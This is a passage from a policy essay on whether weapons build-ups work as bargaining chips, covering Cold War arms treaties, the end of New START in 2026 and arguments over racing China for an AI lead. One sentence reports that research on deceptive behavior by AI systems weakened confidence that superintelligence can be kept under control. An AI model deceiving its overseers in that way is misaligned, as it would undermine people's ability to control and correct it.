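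The Senate had approved President George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty, which set broadly similar limits, by 95 votes to 0 in 2003 without any comparable payment. Obama's reputation as a dove may explain only part of the difference, since Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008. New START expired in February 2026, but Cooper expects the Navy to take until at least 2040 to replace its missile submarines.

### The case for having supporters

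Governments did trade some bargaining chips. The United States limited its missile defenses in 1972 and destroyed its Pershing II missiles after 1987. Programs are also easier to interrupt than Hayes's account might suggest. Time's *The Detente Dilemma* complains that every new American weapon of the 1970s had to run "a gauntlet of objections", and lists five that were cancelled or delayed: the B-70 bomber, the ABM, the B-1, the MX and the Trident II missile. But supporters of the last three outlasted the objections, and all three later entered service, the B-1 after Reagan revived it.

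A weapon that nobody wants is poor leverage, because the rival can wait for the legislature to cancel it. Firm supporters can make the threat to finish a weapon more believable. Miller granted that domestic obstacles protect the United States from bad agreements.

How much a threat needs political supporters depends on why it works. Post and Sechser's *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining* describes two explanations of why visible military steps might strengthen a threat in a crisis. The steps may tie leaders' hands, because backing down would hurt them politically and damage their reputations. They may instead shift the balance of power. In an arms negotiation, supporters who tie a government's hands will also resist a trade, but a weapon that the rival fears for its military effects needs less political support to work as a threat. The Pershing II had some of both advantages,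 since Moscow feared it and NATO governments had staked their reputations on deploying it.

Cooper proposes a coalition of moderate doves, who would accept a small build-up because it could lead to arms control, and moderate hawks, who would accept arms control in return for the build-up. Nancy Gallagher, a disarmament scholar whom he quotes, fears that this approach would require superiority in every important weapon. Cooper replies that it need not, and recommends inexpensive programs with limited aims. The coalition might well pass a budget, but it would be harder to hold together once a treaty was ready, because the hawks would then have to give up the weapons they had joined to get.

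### Chips that are easier to trade

A government can trade away a weapon most easily before anyone depends on it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972 when they limited lasers and other future missile defenses. But an early program may not frighten the rival much unless the rival worries about what the program could become, as Moscow did with Safeguard.

A weapon is also easier to give up if no military service is counting on it, as with the binary shell. But that may not last, because others can begin to sponsor the weapon, as happened with the cruise missile.

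A fixed expiry date could make a weapon built as a bargaining chip easier to give up. Congress might fund a program for two years, so that its supporters would need to win a new vote to continue it. The Pentagon's one-year plan for the cruise missile was only an informal understanding that outsiders could not enforce. For the Navy's new nuclear cruise missile, current law instead sets a deadline for deployment. An expiry date would also tempt the rival to wait for the funding to end, so it would work only if Congress seemed likely to renew the money when talks failed.

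Publicly stating the terms for giving up a weapon would make it harder for officials to demand more in return later, as Reagan's zero option did with the Pershing II. The MX had no clear public terms until 1992.

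## When build-ups were followed by agreements and when by arms races

The seven American programs ended in very different ways, which the table compares. It counts the years from when the United States proposed, approved or first tested each weapon to the agreement that came closest to removing it. SDI has no such agreement, so its row uses START I, which did not restrict the program.

| Weapon | Offered for trade? | Did Moscow match it? | Agreement, and years until it | Given up? | Did the agreement last? |
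|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | Yes | It already had a system, and scaled back its plans | ABM Treaty, 3 | Mostly | Until 2002 |
| MIRVs | Only on terms Moscow was almost certain to refuse | Yes | START II, 24 | On land only, years later | Never took effect |
| Pershing II and GLCMs | Yes, on public terms | It already had the SS-20, and deployed more missiles | INF Treaty, 8 | Yes | Until 2019 |
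| MX | Vaguely until 1992, then clearly | It already had similar missiles | START II, 10 | Yes | Never took effect |
| SDI | No | Briefly, before turning to countermeasures | START I, 8 | Not in a trade | Until 2009 |
| SLCMs | At first, but Washington refused a deal in 1976 | Yes | Political declarations, 19 | Withdrawn in 1991 without a treaty | Never binding |
| Binary chemical weapons | Yes, without precise terms | It had a secret program of its own | Chemical Weapons Convention, 11 | Yes | Still in force, though Moscow hid some of its work |

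The United States gave up three of these weapons under agreements that took effect: Safeguard, the Pershing II with its accompanying cruise missiles, and the binary shell. Moscow most clearly responded in kind to MIRVs and sea-launched cruise missiles. In both cases, Washington had passed up a chance to trade while it was ahead.

The weapons programs began between 1968 and 1983, but six of the seven agreements came after Gorbachev took power in 1985. This timing makes it harder to credit the programs with producing the agreements.

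### Too many coincidences?

Woolf complains that people start from a treaty and look back for the spending that preceded it. She thinks build-ups were never the only cause of agreements and may sometimes have been unnecessary. She also worries that people now use the bargaining-chip argument as an "excuse for continued funding for all nuclear weapons programs".

Cooper replies that there is "too much coincidence in the Cold War experience to easily dismiss it". Three times, the United States moved to close a gap and Moscow later agreed to limits on the same kind of weapon. He adds that Reagan's officials had predicted this result when they asked Congress to fund the weapons. He accepts that Soviet politics and economics mattered, but thinks such factors usually matter less than military power.

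He also questions whether Gorbachev is a separate explanation. The cost of the arms race may have helped bring a reformer to power and given him a reason to seek better relations. Linton Brooks, the chief American negotiator for START, told Cooper that his Soviet counterpart had privately admitted that economic worries added to the pressure. One remembered conversation is weak evidence, and Cooper notes that some historians doubt the arms race pushed the Soviet economy into collapse. But Woolf oversimplifies by treating Gorbachev's reforms as unrelated to American policy.

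The coincidences are weaker evidence than Cooper suggests, because they are not independent. Moscow signed the INF Treaty and START I within four years, both under Gorbachev, while it was also changing its policy on chemical weapons and foreign inspectors. If Gorbachev's change of policy explains one of these agreements, it probably explains much of the others. The ABM Treaty is the only separate case, and in that case Moscow had its own reasons to doubt missile defense.

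Woolf's explanation is also incomplete, because Gorbachev's reforms don't by themselves explain why he accepted such lopsided terms in the INF Treaty.

### What happens when only treaties count

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, the United States and a rival hold 40 sets of talks. The United States is building a relevant weapon during 30 of them and refrains from building one during the other ten.

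| | Talks | Agreements | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a build-up | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| Without a build-up | 10 | 4 | 40% |

Building makes no difference in this example, but an analyst who looks only at the 16 agreements will find that 12 of them (75 percent) followed a build-up. That share comes entirely from how often the United States was building, even though it looks like strong support for bargaining chips. During the Cold War the United States was nearly always building something, so almost any treaty would have followed a build-up. Critics make the same mistake if they start from an arms race and look back for the American weapon that set it off.

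The answer also depends on the end date the analyst chooses. In October 1984, the director's office of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency reviewed the record in *Arms Control With and Without Agreements*. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed three agreements on strategic arms, yet the number of American missile warheads had doubled and the Soviet number had quadrupled. The paper concluded that Moscow, given a choice between limiting American forces and protecting its own build-up, had "consistently chosen the latter". It was so pessimistic about treaties that it recommended looking for "arms control without agreements".

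The American build-up was then about five years old, and by this account it had achieved nothing in negotiations. Three months later Moscow agreed to new talks. Someone judging the build-up would have called it a failure in 1984 but a success in 1991. Advocates can fairly say that pressure takes time, but unless they set a limit, no case can count as evidence against their argument.

A better study would include failed talks, which a list of treaties leaves out. Nelson (2013), in *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, assembled a dataset of about 43 successful and unsuccessful negotiations between 1945 and 2010. Nixon and Kissinger had kept American forces in Europe as leverage for talks on mutual troop cuts there. Those talks opened in 1973 and ended in 1989 without an agreement. Nelson blames a lack of interest among senior leaders and proposals that did little about the threats each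 side perceived.

Nelson's main finding is that negotiators reach modest agreements faster than broader ones, but that the modest ones don't last as well. Like START II, this is a reason not to judge any strategy only by whether it leads to signed agreements. Nelson did not set out to test whether build-ups help.

To judge a single case, an analyst has to say what the United States would have done instead of building. It might have done nothing, funded only research, or proposed a mutual ban before either side had the weapon. Moscow could have responded differently to each, so evidence that doing nothing would have failed does not show that the weapon was necessary. The most useful evidence is what Soviet leaders said to each other before and after the American decision, and how they behaved in other talks at the time, such as those at Stockholm in 1986, where the United States had no new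 weapon to trade away.

### Experiments with threats and concessions

Unlike historians, psychologists can run the same negotiation with and without weapons. Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss did this in *The Effect of Threat upon Interpersonal Bargaining* (1960). Pairs of telephone company employees ran two imaginary trucking firms, Acme and Bolt. Each trip earned a player 60 cents, minus one cent for every second it took. The short route included a one-lane stretch that the trucks entered from opposite ends, so one had to let the other through. Each player also had a longer private route, which always lost money.

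In a third of the pairs, neither player could block the road. In another third, Acme had a gate that could stop Bolt's truck, and in the rest, both players had gates. The players couldn't talk to each other. The table gives their average earnings over 20 trips, rounded to the nearest cent.

| | Acme | Bolt | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | 122 | 81 | 203 |
| Only Acme has a gate | −119 | −287 | −406 |
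| Both have gates | −407 | −469 | −875 |

The power to threaten made both players poorer, including the one who held it. Bolt also lost less when only Acme had a gate than when both did, so a player facing an armed rival was better off unarmed. Advocates of unilateral restraint believe something similar about states.

But Acme, the only player with a gate, did much better than Bolt, and governments often care more about being ahead of a rival than about what the two could earn together. The players also used imaginary money. When Philip Gallo, another psychologist, ran a version of the game for real money in 1966, people cooperated much more. No player could offer to remove a gate in return for something, so the experiment tested threats and not bargaining chips.

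In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side announce a series of small concessions, carry them out on schedule, and invite the rival to respond in kind. It would keep enough weapons to defend itself and retaliate if the rival took advantage. In the 1970s and 1980s, Svenn Lindskold and his colleagues tested the plan on volunteers in repeated games similar to the prisoner's dilemma. The volunteers cooperated more with a partner who followed Osgood's plan than with one who simply copied their last move.

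These results show that announced concessions can build trust between people who begin as competitors, but a defense ministry might not respond the same way. A volunteer sees the partner's move at once and decides alone, whereas a government may doubt its satellite evidence and argue about it for a year.

In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman scored recorded events between the United States, the Soviet Union and China by how friendly or hostile they were, then tested whether one government's behavior predicted another's. Washington and Moscow tended to return cooperation with cooperation and hostility with hostility. This is good evidence against the view that Soviet leaders ignored friendly moves, but most of the events were diplomatic, and a government can answer a conciliatory speech with another while it continues to build missiles.

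Studies of military spending found much less reciprocity. Trachtenberg and colleagues quote Richard Foster of the Stanford Research Institute, who found "only a vaguely discernible correlation" between changes in American and Soviet defense budgets. In 1969 he estimated that the Soviet Union was spending $16 to $18 billion a year on strategic forces and increasing the amount, while the United States was spending $8 to $9 billion and cutting back. An official Pentagon history completed in 1981 was more cautious, finding "complex patterns of mutual influence" and warning against sweeping generalizations about action and reaction.

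Trachtenberg and colleagues use this evidence against restraint, but it is an equal problem for the bargaining-chip argument. If Soviet programs mostly followed the needs of the Soviet defense industry, an American build-up would not have changed them much either. The bargaining-chip argument requires that Moscow paid close attention when the United States built weapons and very little when it held back. That is possible, since a new missile is harder to ignore than a decision not to build one, but budget totals cannot show whether it happened.

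### Conditions that may help

Seven cases are too few to properly test which conditions make a trade more likely. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, only a few of which have occurred. Still, some conditions fit the record better than others.

The most common condition was a rival under economic or political strain, which was present in some form for every agreement in the table except the ABM Treaty. But strain can lead to terms that the rival later resents, as Russia did with START II. It also makes it harder to judge how much the weapon contributed to an agreement, because a government that can't afford an arms race may want limits whether or not the other side is building.

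Rough parity seems to help an agreement last. The Soviet Union refused a freeze while it was behind and accepted one after it had caught up, and it would not let the United States keep a lead in MIRVs. But a country usually builds a weapon to get ahead. Parity in one kind of weapon is also not enough if the rival fears another, as when missile defense eventually undid START II.

Specific and limited offers, such as the plan to limit missile defenses to national capitals and the zero option, were more successful than vague ones, such as the offers on the MX before 1992. The ABM and INF treaties also covered things that satellites or inspectors could check, unlike the declarations on sea-launched cruise missiles.

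The evidence for deadlines is weakest, because only the Pershing II had a firm and public one, and it passed without a deal.

### Cooper's build-up and the end of New START

Cooper adds the condition that the United States should race only when it is behind. He thinks it did this before the ABM, INF and START agreements, closing gaps instead of seeking superiority. This is mostly true of the Pershing II, but he also credits MIRVs with helping to produce the ABM Treaty, and the United States was years ahead in MIRVs. The later Soviet response to MIRVs is a good reason to take his condition seriously, but it also weakens his MIRV example.

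He believes the United States is behind again. He cites estimates that Russia has about 4,380 nuclear weapons, deployed or in reserve, compared with about 3,700 for the United States. The gap is much wider in shorter-range weapons, where Russia has almost 2,000 and the United States has 200.

His proposed response is small. The United States would add the 25 to 50 warheads, continue the new sea-launched cruise missile, and study a new heavy ICBM and nuclear-armed hypersonic vehicles, which can maneuver at very high speed. It would also send more conventional medium-range missiles to Asia and Europe. Alongside the three-way treaty, it would propose an immediate freeze on some of the most destabilizing new systems, including weapons that briefly enter orbit before striking.

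Fifty warheads would offset less than 3 percent of Russia's lead in shorter-range weapons, so the increase is a signal about future American plans. Cooper hopes Russia would take the signal seriously because it already spends nearly 6 percent of its national income on its military and has a much smaller economy than America's. A small first step would be cheap and easy to reverse, which suits a bargaining chip, but Russia might conclude that Congress would not pay for much more.

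New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing its central limits while Russia and the United States worked on a new agreement. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Trump rejected the offer, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China. Two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. They saw little agreement about what a new treaty might contain.

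The six months passed without negotiations. In August a source told the Moscow newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). By late September the Kremlin sounded more eager. Its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

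Putin's offer is a problem for Cooper's view that Moscow had no good reason to accept limits while the United States was not expanding its arsenal. The United States had not begun the build-up he recommended, and Russia was still willing to keep the old ceilings. But the offer required Russia to give up little, because those ceilings had never covered its shorter-range weapons.

Russia may also have been worried about what the United States could do next. In July its envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed the treaty's end on American readiness to use reserve nuclear capability, according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire* (2026). Sputnik is Russian state media and Gatilov was assigning blame, so his statement is poor evidence of American plans, but it suggests that Russian officials were thinking about the thousands of warheads the United States keeps in storage.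 If so, the United States may already have had some leverage, and it declined the limits on offer.

On 19 November in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons as a group for the first time. In *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) reported that the leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and did not commit to reducing their arsenals. In its December editorial, the Arms Control Association urged their three countries, along with Britain and France, to freeze the size of their forces and add no warheads to existing missiles and bombers, a freeze that Cooper's first step would break.

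China is the harder case for both proposals. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. A freeze would keep China behind, much as Johnson's proposal would have kept the Soviet Union behind in the 1960s. Beijing has long said it will join talks only when it is on the same level as the other two.

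Every warhead the United States adds to catch up with Russia also puts it further ahead of China. Daryl Kimball, the Arms Control Association's director, has warned that this would tempt China to build faster. Cooper doubts that China could, because he thinks it is already building about as fast as it can. He expects China to become interested in a treaty once it sees that the United States will keep raising the number of weapons it has to match. But he also cites a Pentagon estimate that China could match the current number of deployed American weapons in about a decade, and an increase of 25 to 50 would delay that very little.

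## Building an AI lead in order to negotiate with China

Chris McGuire makes an argument about AI that resembles Cooper's about warheads. He thinks China will accept limits only once it concludes it can't catch up, so the United States should widen its lead first. McGuire worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department and later led American policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council. He made the argument in *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published on 24 September 2026, while Xi Jinping was visiting Trump in Washington.

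By 2026 some leaders of American AI companies were asking governments and rivals to help them slow down. They feared losing control of advanced systems, and they feared falling behind if they stopped alone. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had called racing at all costs "absurd", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

McGuire agrees that the two countries will eventually need a deal. He doesn't expect one soon, because both see leading in AI as a matter of survival and reducing its risks as less important. He estimates that American companies are six months to a year ahead, which is close enough for Beijing to believe it can catch up.

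### Maximum pressure first

Shortly before Trump went to Beijing in May, McGuire argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* for "targeted dialogue, maximum pressure". The United States would talk to China only about AI safety while tightening its controls on exports of AI chips and chipmaking tools.

McGuire considered two alternatives and thought both were reckless. The United States could let China catch up and hope that it kept its promises, or it could wait for an AI disaster frightening enough to change minds in Beijing, as the Cuban Missile Crisis had in Washington and Moscow. He estimated that tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24.

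McGuire also wrote that AI models' power as hacking weapons was doubling every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead would make one country's models four times as powerful as its rival's, an 18-month lead about 23 times, and a 24-month lead 64 times. The rate may not last, and a model that is 64 times better on some measure isn't necessarily 64 times more useful in a war. But the numbers help explain why he thinks an extra year would change China's calculations.

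He also expects the lead to help with compliance. He says nobody could currently verify an agreement and China would probably break it. If China were far behind, it would be afraid to cheat, because superior American AI could detect the cheating and help the United States retaliate.

This would not reassure China that the United States would keep to an agreement. McGuire admits that China would have "little leverage" in such talks, and he thinks it might settle for "even modest constraints" on American AI. The United States would therefore negotiate from a strong position and give up little of its lead.

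### Did trailing states refuse limits?

McGuire supports his plan with a historical claim. He finds no case in which two unequal states agreed to regulate a critical technology and the leader gave up its overall advantage. He also finds none in which the trailing state accepted limits on its own development and deployment before concluding that it had lost the race.

Much of the Cold War record fits the view that a country will reject arms limits that would keep it behind. The Soviet Union turned down a freeze in 1967, while it was behind in offensive missiles. In 1973 Brezhnev rejected a deal that would have left the United States with MIRVs on its land-based missiles and the Soviet Union with none. China has taken the same position on nuclear weapons.

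McGuire counts the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 among the agreements made at parity, but the United States still had a large nuclear advantage at the time. The Soviet Union accepted a ban on testing in the atmosphere and then caught up. McGuire can fairly reply that both countries had already tested a great deal and that the treaty let them continue underground. But this suggests that a trailing state will accept a limit if it can still catch up. China might likewise agree to restrict some dangerous uses of AI well before it would accept a limit on its systems' capabilities.

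In his own account of 1963, McGuire also gives most of the credit to the Cuban Missile Crisis rather than to an American lead. He says nuclear talks had produced nothing of substance before the crisis, and that the two governments signed the test ban and a hotline agreement nine months after it.

The Washington Naval Conference of 1922 is another awkward case for him, because the United States accepted parity with Britain when it had the means to take the lead, although Congress might not have paid for the ships.

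The larger problem is that his own list of treaties suggests parity is the usual route to an agreement. He names eight and says the two sides made seven of them at parity. His main example of a treaty made from a lead is the INF Treaty, which he says locked in an American advantage after Moscow decided it could not afford to go on. He recommends negotiating from a lead because he wants the United States to stay ahead. That is a reasonable aim, but the history of arms control does not show that a lead makes a deal more likely.

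The evidence for the rarer route also comes largely from the last years of the Soviet Union, when the country was in crisis. McGuire hopes Chinese leaders will reach the conclusion Soviet leaders did without such a crisis. Even if they did, China might abandon the deal once it had recovered, as Russia abandoned START II.

Chinese strategists have studied the same events. According to McGuire, leading strategists in the People's Liberation Army describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and think that the Soviet Union's concessions contributed to its decline. They therefore want to avoid repeating the precedent that McGuire finds encouraging.

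### The 2024 case for winning

The idea of using an AI lead against authoritarian rivals became prominent in 2024. That June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay "Situational Awareness". He predicted that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, would give its owners "complete dominance" over everyone else. He titled one section "Maintaining a healthy lead will be decisive for safety".

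That October, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in "Machines of Loving Grace" that a coalition of democracies use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. The following month, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AI as capable as people.

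Aschenbrenner has since founded an investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) compared his essay with events up to May 2026. It found that his forecasts about technology and infrastructure had held up fairly well, but the political changes he expected, including a government takeover of the leading AI companies, had mostly not happened. It also found that research on deceptive behavior by AI systems had weakened his case that people could keep superintelligence under control.

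Amodei's position has changed more visibly. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* reports that in January 2026 he still wanted democracies to outpace autocracies, but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In May, Anthropic wrote that democracies had to lead in AI and should not squander their advantage in computing power. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that by September Amodei had announced a precautionary slowdown, though he still warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk".

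So he still wanted a lead, but he was now prepared to use some of it. The two positions are consistent if a lead is valuable mainly because it lets the leading country slow down.

### Three uses for a lead

People who want the United States to stay ahead of China often combine three different aims.

| Aim | What the United States does with its lead | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| To trade | Limits its own most advanced AI in return for Chinese limits | Washington is willing to stop while it is winning |
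| To dictate terms | Keeps the lead and holds China to limits | China prefers a lasting second place to racing on or fighting |
| To buy time for safety | Slows down, with or without a deal | The lead lasts longer than the safety work |

The case for building an AI lead is a bargaining-chip argument only if the plan is to trade that lead for an agreement. Salib (2026) comes close to this in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, which argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants Washington to threaten to restrict trade in order to get a pacing agreement, under which both countries limit how fast they develop the most capable systems. McGuire also wants an agreement, but one that preserves the American lead, so his plan is closer to dictating terms.

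Gaining time for safety work competes with keeping leverage over China. Suppose the United States is 18 months ahead and stops for a year to work on safety while China continues. Its lead would shrink to six months, and it would lose most of the leverage McGuire wants it to have. If it kept going to protect that leverage, it would get no extra time for safety. It could have both only if China stopped too, which is what the leverage was supposed to achieve.

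A country with a lead may also come to value it more, as happened with the cruise missile. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American companies needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If the lead is meant for that defense, the only Chinese concession that would justify trading it away would be giving up advanced AI.

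Buying time has the advantage of not requiring China's consent. But somebody in the United States has to decide to use the time, and each company worries about the others as well as about China. Jack Clark of Anthropic reprinted a statement on this problem, supported by the heads of Anthropic and another AI company, Safe Superintelligence. The statement called for an "option to buy time" and acknowledged that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

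### A rival who speeds up

China could respond to a growing American lead by working harder to catch up. Asia Times (2026) described a consensus in China that more American restrictions would only push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency. Chinese commentators have an obvious interest in saying that pressure won't work, but there is some evidence that Chinese companies are moving that way. Bessent said Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the best American AI chip they could still get, because they were trying to build their own. He also thought they were many years behind, so the response may come too late to stop McGuire's plan from working.

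State media and commentators had also said that Trump's administration asked for AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, which is the opposite of the conclusion McGuire wants. American pressure can work as McGuire intends only if Beijing interprets it correctly, and an offer to talk may look like weakness.

China could also keep up through theft. McGuire accuses it of smuggling chips and of copying American models by training its own on their answers. Katzke and Futerman point out in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. If China can steal the results of American research, American spending will fund progress in both countries.

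### A rival who strikes

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing fails on its own assumptions. Its supporters say that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a rival with nuclear weapons. If so, China would have good reason to see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centers or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited.

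They describe three situations in which the United States could race without much risk of this:

- China doesn't understand what superintelligence would mean. But then it isn't racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
- The United States keeps its progress secret, which is hard to do with enormous data centers and thousands of employees.
- China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning that it doesn't need to attack.

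McGuire's plan is meant to eliminate the last of these by persuading China that it can't win. If Katzke and Futerman are right, China would be most tempted to strike just when McGuire expects it to negotiate.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also predicted in "Superintelligence Strategy" that great powers would sabotage or bomb a rival's AI project. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines that forecast claim by claim. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, modeled the competition as a series of interactions between the United States and China. In the first version, played only once, cooperation produced the most economic growth, but each side did best by sabotaging the other.

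These are predictions and models, and Chinese leaders might behave much more cautiously. An attack on the United States could start a nuclear war, and they would have to order it before they knew whether the American project would succeed. They would also be less tempted to attack if AI improved military power gradually, because China could then look for cheaper countermeasures, as the Soviet Union did in response to SDI. But a gradual advantage would give the United States less leverage. McGuire's plan works best if China fears the American lead enough to make concessions but not enough to attack, and nobody knows how to produce that level of fear.

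Patell and Guest (2026) suggest in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the United States could lower the risk by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. That would suit a country that wanted its lead to buy time, but one that wanted to dictate terms would have trouble giving such a reassurance, since its leverage would come from the threat.

### Is mutual restraint rational?

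A deal with China is supposed to reduce the danger of losing control of AI, but racing to get one could increase it. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage only if it arrived very suddenly, since rivals could otherwise keep up. A sudden leap would leave little time to learn to control the system, and competition would push companies to move people from safety work to building more capable models. They also worry that whoever controlled such a system would have overwhelming power at home, which would threaten the democracy the race is meant to defend.

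McGuire's partial answer is to widen the gap mainly by slowing China, which doesn't require American companies to go any faster. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish a general technological advantage from a race to superintelligence. But American companies also compete with each other, so holding China back would not necessarily make them more careful.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the AI race is a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if the other does, but would race if it expected the other to race. Many people think it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman assign the following payoffs, with the American one first.

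| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the United States gets a payoff of 10 if both countries hold back, 2 if only it races, 1 if both race, and 0 if only China races. If it thinks China will hold back with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, from racing. Holding back is better when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. Because this threshold is so low, the argument goes, verification could be far from perfect.

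This depends on valuing racing alone at 2. They set the value low because the winner might still face war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. If racing alone were worth 8, the United States would need confidence above 1/3. If it were worth 12, no level of confidence would be enough, because racing alone would be better than mutual restraint, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the disagreement about the AI race is about how much racing alone is worth.

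Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also conclude that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. In a companion article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can restrict how companies develop and release advanced AI, and that outsiders can verify and audit the restrictions.

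Writers who largely share their view still attach conditions. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from an AI ethics program at KU Leuven, concludes that a pause can serve each country's own interest under certain conditions, but leaves open whether those conditions hold today. In a discussion of *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* on the forum LessWrong, its author accepts that both countries could prefer racing to a mutual pause if they thought catastrophe very unlikely and the benefit of winning greater than the harm of losing. Leaders who dismiss the danger may therefore be acting rationally on a mistaken belief, and changing that belief would improve the chances of a deal more than changing the size of the lead would.

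These models are a much stronger argument for mutual restraint than for unilateral restraint. In the table, the United States gets 0, the worst result, if it alone holds back. But the models also give a reason not to race first and negotiate later. If China sees the United States trying to pull further ahead, it will become less confident that the United States would hold back, so racing will look better to China. McGuire assumes instead that China would keep building whatever the United States did, as country B would in the earlier game, and that only the prospect of losing could stop it.

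The two sides also disagree about verification. McGuire says no current agreement could be checked. Katzke and Futerman concede this for AI in general, because armies and businesses use the same systems. But they think a project to build superintelligence would be easier to identify, since it would need huge data centers that satellites can see. They also think inspectors would learn little about military AI if governments kept it outside those data centers.

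They acknowledge that this would become harder if developers could spread the work over many sites or learned to do it with less computing power. The distinction may also be blurrier than they suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic train their most advanced models partly to sell them, so a satellite photograph of a large data center wouldn't show whether a company was building its next product or something far more dangerous. A LawAI commentary reaches the opposite conclusion from McGuire about the size of the lead. A truce makes more sense when the race for a powerful military technology is close, because both countries can then get the technology at about the same time and neither has to fear the other's victory.

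### Three meetings in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. China had shown little interest in technical cooperation at the only earlier round of AI safety talks, in 2024. McGuire, who served in the administration that held those talks, says the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. Later that year, the two countries did agree that a human would always make the decision to use nuclear weapons.

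| Meeting | What the two sides agreed on AI |
|---|---|
| Beijing, May | To pursue further dialogue |
| Washington, September | To set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another exchange in November |
| Shenzhen, November | To keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI |

The Beijing summit produced few major new deals of any kind, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). A center at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) was more hopeful. It said the meeting had put AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks and called the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising".

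CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed in Washington to speed up work on military crisis communications. They adopted Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said that its development must always be "under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump wanted to leave companies free to develop AI so that the United States would keep its lead, and had told reporters earlier that month that "whoever wins with AI wins".

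In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He said the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle" AI and would not allow such measures, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Three days earlier, his Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

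Trump has therefore adopted the pressure that McGuire recommends, but not McGuire's goal of using an American lead to eventually get an agreement on AI development. Trump rejects the kind of controls such an agreement would require. His position is closer to racing to win than to building a bargaining chip, and it gives China no reason to think that the United States would accept limits in return for a concession.

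It also means that nobody has tested McGuire's prediction that China would refuse. Xi's words about human control committed him to nothing, and he too wants companies to adopt AI widely. NIPP, a hawkish American defense institute, believes that Beijing favors AI arms control because it intends to cheat. But the United States hasn't made an offer that would force China to show what limits it would accept.

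The pledge on military AI is a small surprise given McGuire's view in May that nuclear weapons were probably the only case in which the two countries would willingly give up the advantages of using AI. Six months later, Bessent said they had agreed that neither would launch a major military operation without a human involved, and that competition between them had nothing to do with it. The United States got this pledge without needing an 18-month lead. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that it still lets both countries use AI throughout their armed forces, and that neither has explained how it will work.

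## What could be traded in an AI agreement

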